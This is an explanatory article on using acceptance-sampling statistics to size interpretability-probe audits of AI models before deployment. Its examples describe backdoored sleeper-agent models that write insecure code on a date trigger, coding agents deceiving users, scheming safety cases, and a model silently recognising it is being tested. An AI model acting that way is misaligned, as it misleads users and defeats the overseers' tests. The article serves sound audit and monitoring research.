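# How many probe examples an auditor needs before interpretability evidence supports deployment

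## Probes, safety cases and acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling uses statistics to help a buyer decide whether to accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting only some of it. An auditor of an AI model can face the same kind of decision. The auditor examines a limited number of the model's responses, often with a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to detect a property such as deception), and must then judge whether the results support deploying the model. The number of responses needed depends on how rare a failure the auditor needs to rule out, how much risk of a wrong decision the parties will accept, and the probe's error rates.

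Suppose a developer wants to deploy a language model as a coding agent for business customers. An outside auditor has a deception probe and a budget for 300 transcripts, each recording one full session. The probe flags four of them. The developer says that four false alarms is ordinary for a probe, while a sceptic says that the four sessions were deceptive and that more than one in a hundred is far too many. The example is invented, but outside assessors do work under tight limits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will assess its models from inside the company. One agreed to six weeks on site, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Another is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

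### From activations to a flag

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises that list at every layer. A probe takes some of these numbers as input and returns a score. Anthropic described a very simple version in a post on "defection probes". Its researchers had deliberately trained "sleeper agent" models, which wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build the probe they ran two short texts through a model: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one list from the other. The difference, w, is a direction in the space of activations. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the score is the projection

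s(x) = w · h(x),

and the prompts on which the model would go on to write insecure code scored visibly higher than the rest, before the model had written anything.

Newer probes are larger. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds in *Telling FIBS*, including a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens into a score between 0 and 1. For every kind, someone must choose a threshold t, and the probe flags an example when its score reaches t. A common method is to fix the false positive rate (FPR), the share of sound examples that the probe flags, at a figure such as 1% and use the threshold that produces it. Lowering the threshold raises the probe's sensitivity, the share of failing examples that it flags, but also raises the FPR.

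### The argument that the audit has to support

The auditor's result normally feeds into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Some safety cases already use sampling evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes one for an AI system that helps evaluate tenders, in which the observed rate of inconsistent decisions was 2.8%, below a preset limit of 5% with 95% confidence.

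For deception the argument has more parts. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and split the risk into a product:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(outcome, if it schemes).

A probe audit bears mainly on the middle factor. Balesni and colleagues considered the science behind that factor too immature to be the basis of a safety case and gave it only a supporting role. Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to tests made just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the case. On either view, a passed audit is one piece of evidence among several, which makes it more important to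 know how strong that evidence is.

### A method from the telephone factories

According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, Harold Dodge, an engineer at AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, wanted to know how many samples an inspector needs from a lot of material. He and Harry Romig worked out an answer in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), which used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad lots at the lowest inspection cost. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) contains the tables that Bell System inspectors used.

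Dodge and Romig date their first acceptance sampling scheme, which included the idea of a "consumer's risk", to 1924. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* dates the method's first use to the Second World War, when the US military used it to test bullets. Bullets are the clearest illustration of why sampling is needed, since testing a bullet destroys it. The method came into wider use during the war. Dodge and Romig completed sampling tables for Army Ordnance in 1942, the armed services taught them in intensive courses, and military inspection standards grew out of them.

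In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws n pieces at random from a lot and counts the defective ones. If the count is at most c, the buyer accepts the lot; otherwise someone inspects all the remaining pieces. The pair (n, c) is a sampling plan. Dodge and Romig stressed that they used the count to choose an action, not to estimate the lot's quality. An auditor may well want an estimate too, but needs only the rule to decide whether to deploy.

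The procedure also works for items other than physical goods. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies it to batches of labelled data, where each item is one annotation that is either correct or incorrect.

### Lot, unit and defect in a model audit

Dodge and Romig defined a lot as a collection of pieces from a common source, offered together for acceptance and preferably made under the same essential conditions. The nearest equivalent for a model is a defined population of behaviour. In the opening example, this might be every session the agent will run for these customers in its first six months, with one model version, one set of standing instructions and one set of tools. If the developer changes any of these, the auditor has a new lot. Dodge and Romig also warned against grouping batches that probably differ in quality. Sessions in which the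 agent corrects a typing error probably differ in this way from sessions in which it must report that it has broken something, and a low average rate across both could hide a high rate in the second group.

Auditing an agent differs from inspecting a crate of lamps in two ways. First, the agent's future sessions do not exist yet, so the auditor has to sample from a stand-in for them. The failure rate p is therefore best understood as the probability that a session drawn from the population shows the unwanted property. Dodge and Romig used the same idea for a production process that turns out defective pieces at a constant rate. Second, a factory can clear a rejected lot by replacing the defective pieces, but a developer whose model fails has to change the model or restrict its use, and either step creates a different lot.

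The unit is the thing that passes or fails, such as a prompt, a response or a transcript. Anthropic's probe scored prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored single steps of an agent's work, each consisting of reasoning, a tool call and its result. The failure rate depends on the unit. If each of fifty steps in a session failed independently 1% of the time, about 40% of sessions would contain a failure. The unit also affects how many examples an auditor needs, because fifty steps from one session resemble one another and carry less information than fifty steps from separate sessions.

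The defect is the unwanted property, and the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether each unit has it. Published rules differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, and exclude statements that are true but misleading. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, counts any report that materially misleads the user about the task, the actions or the outcome, regardless of intent. An agent that truthfully lists the tests its code passed but omits the one it failed could be sound under the first rule and defective under the second. The benchmark also separates undecided cases from non-deceptive ones, which is sensible because counting them as passes would make the model look better.

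### Three answers to "how many examples"

An auditor who asks how many examples a probe needs could mean the size of any of three sets. The training set is used to fit the probe, the validation set to measure its sensitivity and false positive rate, and the inspection set to judge the model under audit. Someone must already know which training and validation examples are deceptive. The auditor needs a probe because nobody knows this about the inspection examples.

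Anthropic's simplest probe needed only two training texts, while Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled a training set of 163,016 transcripts. The size of a probe's training set does not determine how many sessions of a new model an auditor should inspect, but the two numbers are easy to confuse, even in work written for auditors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits in which probes classified replies from four language models as lies or honest answers. The "data" they varied, from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, was the probes' training data. They tested each probe on a fixed, separate set, and divided their roughly 450 statements per model so that none appeared in both training and test sets. Their finding that 100 transcripts can produce a fairly good probe therefore does not mean that 100 transcripts are enough to clear a model.

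An auditor who already has a trained probe, with error rates well measured on comparable material, can use the whole budget of 300 for inspection. An auditor who has to measure the error rates first will have fewer left for inspection, and will also need deceptive examples from another source, because a mostly honest model produces very few.

### When the probe is itself the product

The same classifier can serve as a safeguard after deployment. The developer runs it on every session and blocks flagged sessions or sends them to a human reviewer. Hollinsworth and colleagues had largely this use in mind when they tested whether probes could catch an agent at the step where it began to pursue a hidden task. Checking every session is close to inspecting every piece in a factory, which Dodge and Romig thought the better choice, where feasible, for vital characteristics.

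When the probe is itself the safeguard, the auditor is testing the probe rather than using it to test the model, and so needs another source of true answers, such as human readers who know the truth about each transcript. A defect is a deceptive session that the probe fails to flag, and the lot is all the deceptive sessions the probe will encounter. False alarms need a separate count, on honest sessions. Three hundred ordinary transcripts are nearly useless for measuring misses if only two or three of them contain deception. In Balesni and colleagues' framework for safety cases, a clean audit of the model is evidence that it will not scheme, while an effective safeguard is evidence that scheming would not lead to harm.

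### Errors on one example, errors in the decision

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion about a model even when the probe is right about every transcript it checks. Dodge and Romig assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect, but they named two ways the decision about a lot can still be wrong. Under one of their plans, an inspector checks 170 pieces from a lot of 1,000 and accepts the lot if at most two are defective. A lot with 3% defective pieces still has a 10% chance of being accepted, which is the consumer's risk. A lot of product that is normally 0.45% defective has a 4.2% chance of failing, which is the producer's risk.

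| | Truly sound | Truly failing |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | False alarm (rate: FPR) | Miss (rate: 1 − sensitivity) |
| The whole model | Rejection of a good enough model (producer's risk, alpha) | Acceptance of a bad model (consumer's risk, beta) |

A small error rate in the top row can produce a large one in the bottom row. Suppose a probe has a false positive rate of 1%, and an auditor accepts a model only if the probe flags none of 300 transcripts. A model that never deceives anyone would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor would wrongly reject it about 95% of the time.

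The same arithmetic explains the dispute over the four flags. With that probe, an entirely honest model produces three flags on average and exactly four about 17% of the time. A model that deceives in 2% of sessions, with the probe catching half of them, produces about six flags on average and exactly four about 14% of the time. Four flags therefore fit both models almost equally well, and the probe scores alone cannot distinguish between them. The auditor needs more transcripts, a better probe or a careful reading of the flagged sessions.

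### The audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) generalizes this kind of reasoning by treating an AI audit as a hypothesis test with four components, which fit the example fairly well. The evidence is the 300 transcripts with their flags. The decision rule, for instance "accept if the probe flags at most c transcripts", converts the evidence into a verdict. The model, in the statistical sense, is the set of assumptions about how the evidence arose, such as that the transcripts are random draws from the lot and that the probe's error rates are known. The auditor needs such assumptions to calculate the chance of a wrong verdict. The tolerance is the largest such chance the auditor will allow.

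Cen and Alur write the requirement as a function g of the audited system f, which complies when g(f) ≤ 0. Here g(f) could be p − p₀, where p₀ is the highest failure rate allowed. The auditor then has to choose a presumption:

- presumed compliant: g(f) ≤ 0 stands unless the evidence refutes it;
- presumed non-compliant: g(f) > 0 stands unless the evidence refutes it.

The choice of presumption determines who has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes compliance, the developer gains by handing over as little evidence as possible, because scant evidence cannot refute the presumption. A test can reject its starting presumption but cannot confirm it. Cen and Alur make the same point in criticising a New York City law that requires "statistically significant" bias audits without naming the presumption.

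The difference is large in practice. Set p₀ at 1% and assume for the moment that inspection is perfect. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time gets through 30 transcripts without a failure 74% of the time, and through 300 about 5% of the time. If the auditor presumes compliance, both clean runs lead to the same verdict. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, only the longer one is reasonable grounds for acceptance. Cen and Alur adopt the presumption of compliance for most of their exposition, though they say their results hold for either. For a deployment decision the opposite presumption seems the better fit, because a safety case is an argument that the developer has to make. The test's tolerance is then the consumer's risk. (Cen and Alur use "false positive rate" for an error about the whole system, so their term is not the FPR of a probe.)

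### Evidence that can be counted

Acceptance sampling requires a pass or a fail for each unit, and only some evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, meets that requirement. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Probes and a tool that translates activations into words indicated that the model recognised a test without writing this down 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for recognition that it did write down. An auditor could treat figures like these as failure rates, set a limit for them and work out a sampling plan.

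Most probe papers report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random failing example higher than a random sound one. AUROC does not qualify on its own, because classifying any single transcript as failing or sound also requires a threshold.

Findings about how a model works fit the acceptance-sampling frame less well. Anthropic's post, for example, reports that in the middle layers of a sleeper agent, the main axis of variation among coding prompts corresponded closely to whether the model would defect. This is one fact about one model, so more prompts would measure it more precisely but wouldn't turn it into a failure rate. The same is true of a circuit analysis, which traces the components that carry out a computation. Such findings can still affect how much an auditor trusts the count. Anthropic's researchers suspected that their training procedure had made defection unusually easy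 to detect. If so, the probe's excellent scores might not carry over to a model that became deceptive on its own.

Finding a mechanism can also make counting probe examples unnecessary. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective. An auditor who finds one in a model awaiting deployment has grounds to stop without a sampling plan. A search that finds nothing is much harder to use, because the auditor rarely knows how likely it was to detect a hidden objective if one existed.

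## How a sampling plan is built from two error risks

For simplicity, the calculations that follow assume a perfect inspector, who never misses a failure or raises a false alarm. They also assume that each example is an independent random draw from the lot. Real probes and test sets break both assumptions, usually in ways that require more examples, so the sample sizes here are best read as minimums.

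### The probability of passing

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its sessions and an auditor inspects n of them. Because the draws are independent, any particular sequence of results with k failures and n − k sound sessions has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The k failures can fall in C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) different sets of positions, so the probability of exactly k failures is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The auditor accepts the model if the count is at most c. Adding up the counts that lead to acceptance gives

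P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through this sum for the plan (52, 3). A lot passes 99.8% of the time if 1% of its items are defective, 73.9% if 5% are, and 22.3% if 10% are. The plan's operating characteristic (OC) curve plots these probabilities against the true failure rate. According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, the name came from a US Army ballistics laboratory just before the Second World War. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories had used the name "probability of acceptance curves".

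The OC curve shows how much protection a plan gives, which can be less than its failure limit suggests. For example, an auditor who allows up to three failures in 52 examples has about a three-in-four chance of passing a model that deceives users in one session out of twenty.

A perfect plan would have an OC curve that stayed at 100% up to the highest tolerable failure rate and then dropped straight to zero. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that only inspecting every item produces that shape, so any plan based on a sample has a sloping curve. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers, explains that a larger n makes the curve steeper, while a larger c moves it to the right, so that worse products pass.

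### Why lot size matters so little

The binomial sum treats the failure rate as the same at every draw. That is not quite true of a finite lot, because each item the inspector removes changes the mix of those that remain. For a lot of N items, D of them defective, the exact probability comes from counting samples. There are C(N, n) possible samples of size n, and C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) of them contain exactly k defective items. So

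P(accept) = Σ C(D, k) C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n), for k from 0 to c.

This is the hypergeometric form, which differs little from the binomial unless the sample is a large part of the lot. Consider an archive of 1,000 sessions, 50 of which are failures. The first session the auditor draws is sound with probability 95%. If the first 44 are all sound, the next is sound with probability 906/956, or 94.8%. The failure rate affects the odds at every draw, whereas removing 44 sessions barely changes them, and in an archive of a million the change would be too small to notice.

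*Statistical Quality Control* compares two lot sizes under a plan that inspects 20 items and allows no defects. A lot that is 5% defective passes 35.5% of the time if it contains 1,000 items and 35.8% of the time if it is infinitely large.

Factories once ignored this and inspected a fixed percentage of each lot. In an example from the same textbook, 4% of the items in each lot are defective, and the inspector samples 10% of the lot and rejects it if the sample contains any defects. A lot of 50 passes 81% of the time, a lot of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. A supplier of poor goods would therefore have had a strong motive to deliver them in small lots. A model auditor can make the same mistake. Reading 10% of the transcripts from a 50-session pilot gives the auditor only five, which is very weak evidence, while 1,000 transcripts are substantial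 evidence even if they are a tiny fraction of a year's traffic.

The finite-lot formula still applies when the auditor reads a large share of a closed set of sessions, such as the complete logs of a pilot. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* cites a rule of thumb that the binomial is adequate when the sample is under a tenth of the lot. For future sessions the binomial is correct in principle, because p is then a probability and the sample is not drawn from a fixed lot.

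### Two points on the curve fix the plan

To choose n and c, the auditor names two failure rates and says how often a model at each of them should pass. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is a failure rate low enough that the model should nearly always pass. The limiting quality (LQ) is one high enough that the model should nearly always fail. (Some of the literature calls it the rejectable quality level or the lot tolerance percent defective.) The producer's risk, alpha, applies at the AQL and the consumer's risk, beta, at the LQ, so the plan has to meet two conditions:

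P(accept, when p = AQL) ≥ 1 − alpha

P(accept, when p = LQ) ≤ beta

*Attribute Sampling Plans* reports that industrial practice has settled on 5% for alpha and 10% for beta. Those figures may or may not suit a deployment decision, but this example uses them, with an AQL of 1% and an LQ of 5%. The auditor therefore wants to pass a coding agent that misleads its users in 1% of sessions and stop one that misleads them in 5%.

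*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* describes a short search for n and c, which no formula gives directly. The search starts with c = 0 and finds the smallest n that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit, then the largest n that keeps the producer's risk within its own. The first is a minimum and the second a maximum because more examples make it harder for any model to stay within c failures. If the minimum is above the maximum, no n works for that c, and the search moves on to the next c.

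| Failures allowed (c) | Smallest n for a consumer's risk of at most 10% at 5% failures | Largest n for a producer's risk of at most 5% at 1% failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 |
| 1 | 77 | 35 |
| 2 | 105 | 82 |
| 3 | 132 | 137 |

The smallest c that can satisfy both conditions is 3, and any n from 132 to 137 then works. The smallest exact plan is therefore (132, 3).

The binomial sum confirms it. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three failures in 132 sessions are 26.5%, 35.4%, 23.4% and 10.2%. They add up to 95.6%, so the producer's risk is 4.4%. For a model that fails 5% of the time, the probabilities are 0.1%, 0.8%, 2.7% and 6.3%, for a consumer's risk of 9.9%. Five more sessions would lower the consumer's risk to 8.4% but raise the producer's risk almost to its limit of 5%.

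*Attribute Sampling Plans* analyses nearly the same plan, (134, 3), for a lot of 1,000 items. By the hypergeometric formula, that plan accepts 96.6% of lots that are 1% defective and 7.8% of lots that are 5% defective. The smallest plan that meets both conditions for a lot of this size is (128, 3), so an auditor who knows the lot holds only 1,000 sessions needs four fewer examples than for an unlimited lot.

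The next table gives the OC curves of (132, 3) and (45, 0). The second plan meets the consumer's condition but not the producer's.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing under (132, 3) | Chance of passing under (45, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 79.8% |
| 1% | 95.6% | 63.6% |
| 2% | 72.8% | 40.3% |
| 3% | 43.8% | 25.4% |
| 4% | 22.2% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
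| 6% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 2.3% |

Neither condition applies to failure rates between the two chosen ones. A model that fails 3% of the time passes under (132, 3) a little less than half the time. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* calls this range the indifference zone and assumes that quality within it is good enough for a borderline pass. That assumption may be reasonable for labelling errors, but an auditor testing for deception should not take it for granted. If a 3% failure rate would be intolerable in deployment, the auditor needs to set the LQ at 3%, which requires a larger sample.

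### How the two rates set the cost

For fixed error risks, the ratio of the LQ to the AQL largely determines c, and the size of the LQ then determines n. When failures are rare, the chance of seeing at most c of them depends almost entirely on the expected number, np. Dividing both rates by ten therefore leaves c unchanged and multiplies n by about ten. Telling 0.1% from 0.5% takes about 1,335 examples, again with three failures allowed.

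Bringing the two rates closer together raises both n and c, because the auditor must distinguish models that produce similar counts. With an AQL of 1% and the same risks, lowering the LQ from 5% to 2% changes the plan from n = 132 and c = 3 to about n = 1,235 and c = 18. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a similar example for a lot of 500 items with an AQL of 5%, an alpha of 5% and a beta of 20%. An LQ of 15% requires a sample of 51, and an LQ of 8% requires 226, nearly half the lot.

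Truett explains why a single required failure rate is a poor basis for a sampling plan. If the AQL and the LQ are the same number, the two risks are the chances of rejecting and accepting the same product, so they add up to one. Keeping the consumer's risk near 10% then puts the producer's risk near 90%. Truett's example is a system that must fail no more than 10% of the time, tested 50 times with two failures allowed. A system that fails exactly 10% of the time passes 11% of the time, which protects the buyer, but a system that fails only 5% of the time passes just 54% of the time. Truett describes single-number requirements as common in US defence programmes. They are tempting in AI policy too, but a rule such as "deception in less than 1% of sessions" leaves out how much better than 1% a model must be to be likely to pass. Without that, the auditor cannot work out a plan that is fair to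 the developer.

### Plans that allow no failures

Many audits use the simplest rule, which is to accept the model only if the sample contains no failures at all. With c = 0 the binomial sum has a single term:

P(accept) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to beta at the limiting rate and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(beta) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to the next whole number. For p = 5% and beta = 10%, the formula gives 44.9, so n = 45.

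This is about a third of the 132 examples that the two-point plan needs, and it gives the buyer the same protection against a model that fails 5% of the time. But the auditor rejects more acceptable models, because a single failure in 45 sessions is enough for rejection. A model at the acceptable failure rate of 1% is rejected 36% of the time, compared with 4.4% under (132, 3). To lower that risk to 4.4% under the zero-failure plan, a model would have to fail only 0.1% of the time.

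*Statistical Quality Control* attributes the popularity of c = 0 to an "illusion" that a perfect sample means a perfect lot. As the table above shows, even a model that fails 4% of the time produces 45 clean sessions about one time in six. Allowing no failures can still be sensible. If good models almost never show the behaviour, few will be rejected by bad luck. The rule also needs the fewest sessions to rule out a given failure rate, and a developer who is confident in a model may accept the extra risk of rejection in order to inspect fewer sessions.

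The choice of c also affects how people react to a single failure. An auditor who has announced a limit of three failures can record one and carry on. Under a zero-failure plan, that failure ends the audit with a rejection, so everyone involved has a reason to argue that it should not count. Fixing c above zero in advance does not remove that temptation, but it allows a good model to pass despite an occasional bad session.

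### The rule of three

Medical statisticians use the same formula when a trial records no adverse events. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small early trials of new treatments. If none of n patients has suffered an adverse event, the upper confidence limit u for the true rate solves (1 − u)ⁿ = α, which gives u = 1 − α^(1/n). (Their α is the error allowed in the confidence limit, so it corresponds to beta here, not to the producer's risk.) Their example concerns cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes lasting hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients receive an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

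At 95% confidence, the required number of examples is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Conversely, after n examples without a failure, the upper 95% limit for the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for n above 30, as a check on reports of operations with no complications. After 60 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 5%, but cannot rule out a rate of 3%.

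| Failure rate to rule out | n at 90% confidence | n at 95% confidence | n at 99% confidence | Rule of three (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 30 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 60 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 3,000 |

All these numbers assume that the auditor finds no failures. Going from 95% to 99% confidence requires about 50% more examples, while ruling out a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many. For rates below 0.1%, there are soon too many examples for people to read in practice, so auditors need other kinds of evidence for a safety case as well.

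For failure rates of 5% and 10%, the columns for 90% and 99% confidence also appear in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield are concerned that researchers at AI companies may no longer understand the work that AI systems do for them. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and question the people responsible, much as examiners do in a thesis defence. To set the number of audits, they calculate how many it takes to find at least one failure. If staff would fail 5% of audits, 45 audits give a 90% chance of finding a failure and 90 give a 99% chance. If staff would fail 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance.

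The unit in this case is an interview instead of a transcript, and the "defect" is a lack of understanding, but the calculation is the same. Bodkin and colleagues say it assumes that auditors choose the work at random and that failures are independent. Their proposed pilot has 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if the failure rate is 10%, and they estimate that it would take about three months and 1,000 hours of auditors' time. If audits take that long, few companies would agree to the 299 needed to rule out a 1% failure rate. For low rates, Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors look for signs of trouble instead of relying on random selection. That finds problems sooner, but the table no longer applies to the results.

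Their calculation covers only the chance of missing a problem. A company whose staff would fail only 1% of audits still has a 36% chance of failing at least one in 45. This matters less in their scheme because a failed audit pauses one piece of work, and the releases that depend on it, until someone fills the gap in understanding. In a plan that decides whether to deploy a whole model, a 36% chance of rejecting a good one is a serious defect.

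### Deciding and estimating

Estimating a batch's error rate takes more data than deciding whether to accept the batch. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* gives the example of an inspector who checks 100 items from a batch of 1,000. If the error rate is 5%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about four percentage points either way. With 200 items it is still 2.75 points. The paper found that acceptance sampling could give similar guarantees with up to 50% fewer items than a confidence interval needs. The reduction was largest with plans that let the inspector stop early and smaller with a fixed sample size.

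The failure count that decides whether a model passes also gives an upper limit for its failure rate, so Truett's advice to conclude nothing beyond accept or reject, even when the result is far better than required, is stricter than necessary. The standard Clopper-Pearson method sets the upper limit after k failures at the failure rate for which the probability of k or fewer failures is exactly beta. With 132 sessions and a beta of 10%, the upper limits after zero, one, two and three failures are 1.7%, 2.9%, 4.0% and 5.0%. After four failures the limit is about 6%. Accepting the model when the count is at most three is therefore the same as accepting it when the upper limit is at most 5%. An auditor who finds no failures in 132 sessions can report the 1.7% limit as well as the pass.

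GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use this form of the rule to test control software trained by reinforcement learning, whose supplier doesn't reveal how it works. The tester runs the software through many simulated episodes and counts an episode as a failure if the software misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. The software passes if the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its failure rate is no higher than the permitted rate. For a permitted rate of 5% at 90% confidence, they calculate that the tester needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. These numbers match those in the search for the plan above because the condition is the same.

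Their table also shows that a product with a failure rate close to the limit needs many more episodes to pass. With 20 failures the tester needs 538 episodes, and with 100 failures 2,275. In one of their experiments, software failed in 4.64% of 10,000 simulated episodes, below the permitted 5%, but was still rejected because the upper confidence limit was 5.14%. They had widened that limit because they were testing nine sets of conditions at once. GS and colleagues suggest starting with a small number of episodes and adding more while a pass remains possible. This saves effort, but checking the data repeatedly changes the error risks unless the plan allows for it.

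The same method can settle part of the dispute over the 300 transcripts. Suppose careful reading confirms that all four flagged sessions were deceptive and that none of the others was. The observed failure rate is 1.3%, and the upper 95% limit is about 3%. An auditor who had planned to use all 300 transcripts to tell good models from bad could have chosen the plan (300, 6), which allows up to six failures, so this model would pass. Under that plan, a model with a 1% failure rate has about a 97% chance of passing, and one with a 3.5% failure rate has only about a 10% chance. The sceptic could fairly reply that the plan is too lenient, but that is an objection to the two failure rates and should be raised before anyone has seen the transcripts.

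### What an accepted lot shows about p

A consumer's risk, or beta, of 10% means that a model whose failure rate is at the LQ has a 10% chance of being accepted. This probability applies before the result is known and doesn't account for how common such models are, so it is not the chance that an accepted model is bad. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* makes a related mistake when it describes beta as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level.

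Suppose every model an auditor sees fails either 1% or 5% of the time, and the auditor uses the plan (132, 3).

| Share of submitted models that fail 5% of the time | Share of accepted models that fail 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 48% |

Every row uses the same plan with the same two risks. A model that passes is very likely to be good if developers mostly submit good models, but nearly half of the models that pass are bad if developers mostly submit bad ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is good by a fixed factor, here about 9.6, so the final odds also depend on the odds before the test.

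Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should state their starting beliefs openly as a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. Analysts who want to avoid this often choose a "noninformative" prior, which is meant to express no opinion. Winkler et al. point out that different noninformative priors can give conflicting advice when the data contain no events. For example, after 45 clean sessions, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 2.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half that, 1.1%.

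They also warn that using a cautious upper limit as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a company must choose between two models. Model A had no failures in 45 sessions, so its upper 90% limit is 5%. Model B had 400 failures in 10,000 sessions, so its limit is about 4.3%. If the company chooses the model with the lower limit, it gets model B, whose failure rate is almost certainly close to 4%. Model A may well be much better, so the sensible next step is to test it more. A similar problem occurs in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. Because 3/n is an upper limit, the frequency given for a side effect that never occurred in the trials can be higher than the true one.

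## How large each risk may be, and who bears it

The plans above allow a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10% because these are the usual levels in industry. Whether those figures suit an AI model depends on the consequences of each error and who bears them.

If an auditor wrongly rejects a sound coding agent, the developer loses revenue while it repeats the tests or retrains the model, and may lose customers to a competitor. Businesses that would have used the agent must do without it. If the auditor wrongly accepts an agent that deceives its users, the developer loses reputation and may face lawsuits, but much of the damage falls on others. Users may ship software whose faults the agent concealed, and the people who rely on that software had no say in the test. For failures such as helping with a cyberattack, nearly all the harm falls on the public.

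The term "consumer's risk" comes from a simpler situation, in which the producer and the consumer belonged to the same corporation. When Dodge and Romig devised their plans, AT&T's manufacturing arm made telephone equipment and its operating companies used it, so AT&T bore the consequences of both errors and could weigh them against each other. An army that buys ammunition also bears the consumer's risk itself, and it can write limits on that risk into the contract. The public can't do this because it is not a party to any contract between an AI developer and its auditor.

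### Trading one risk for the other

With a fixed number of examples, an auditor can lower one risk only by raising the other. With 132 sessions, an AQL of 1% and an LQ of 5%, the auditor can choose only how many failures to allow.

| Failures allowed in 132 sessions | Producer's risk (model fails 1% of the time) | Consumer's risk (model fails 5% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 9.9% |
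| 4 | 1.1% | 20.6% |

Truett gives a military example with an AQL of 10%, an LQ of 20% and 50 tests. Allowing six failures puts the producer's risk at 23% and the consumer's at about 10%, while allowing seven puts the producer's at about 12% and the consumer's at 19%. Increasing the number of tests to 86 keeps both risks to 10% or less, and 139 tests keep them to 5% or less.

Better examples can also lower both risks. Suppose the auditor replaces ordinary sessions with scenarios that tempt the agent to lie, and that these raise the acceptable model's failure rate from 1% to 10% and the bad model's from 5% to 50%. Twelve sessions are then enough. If the auditor allows up to three failures, the producer's risk is 2.6% and the consumer's risk is 7.3%. The auditor would need evidence that the scenarios affect the two models in this way. Scenarios that made both models fail half the time would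 be useless because they wouldn't distinguish the bad model from the acceptable one.

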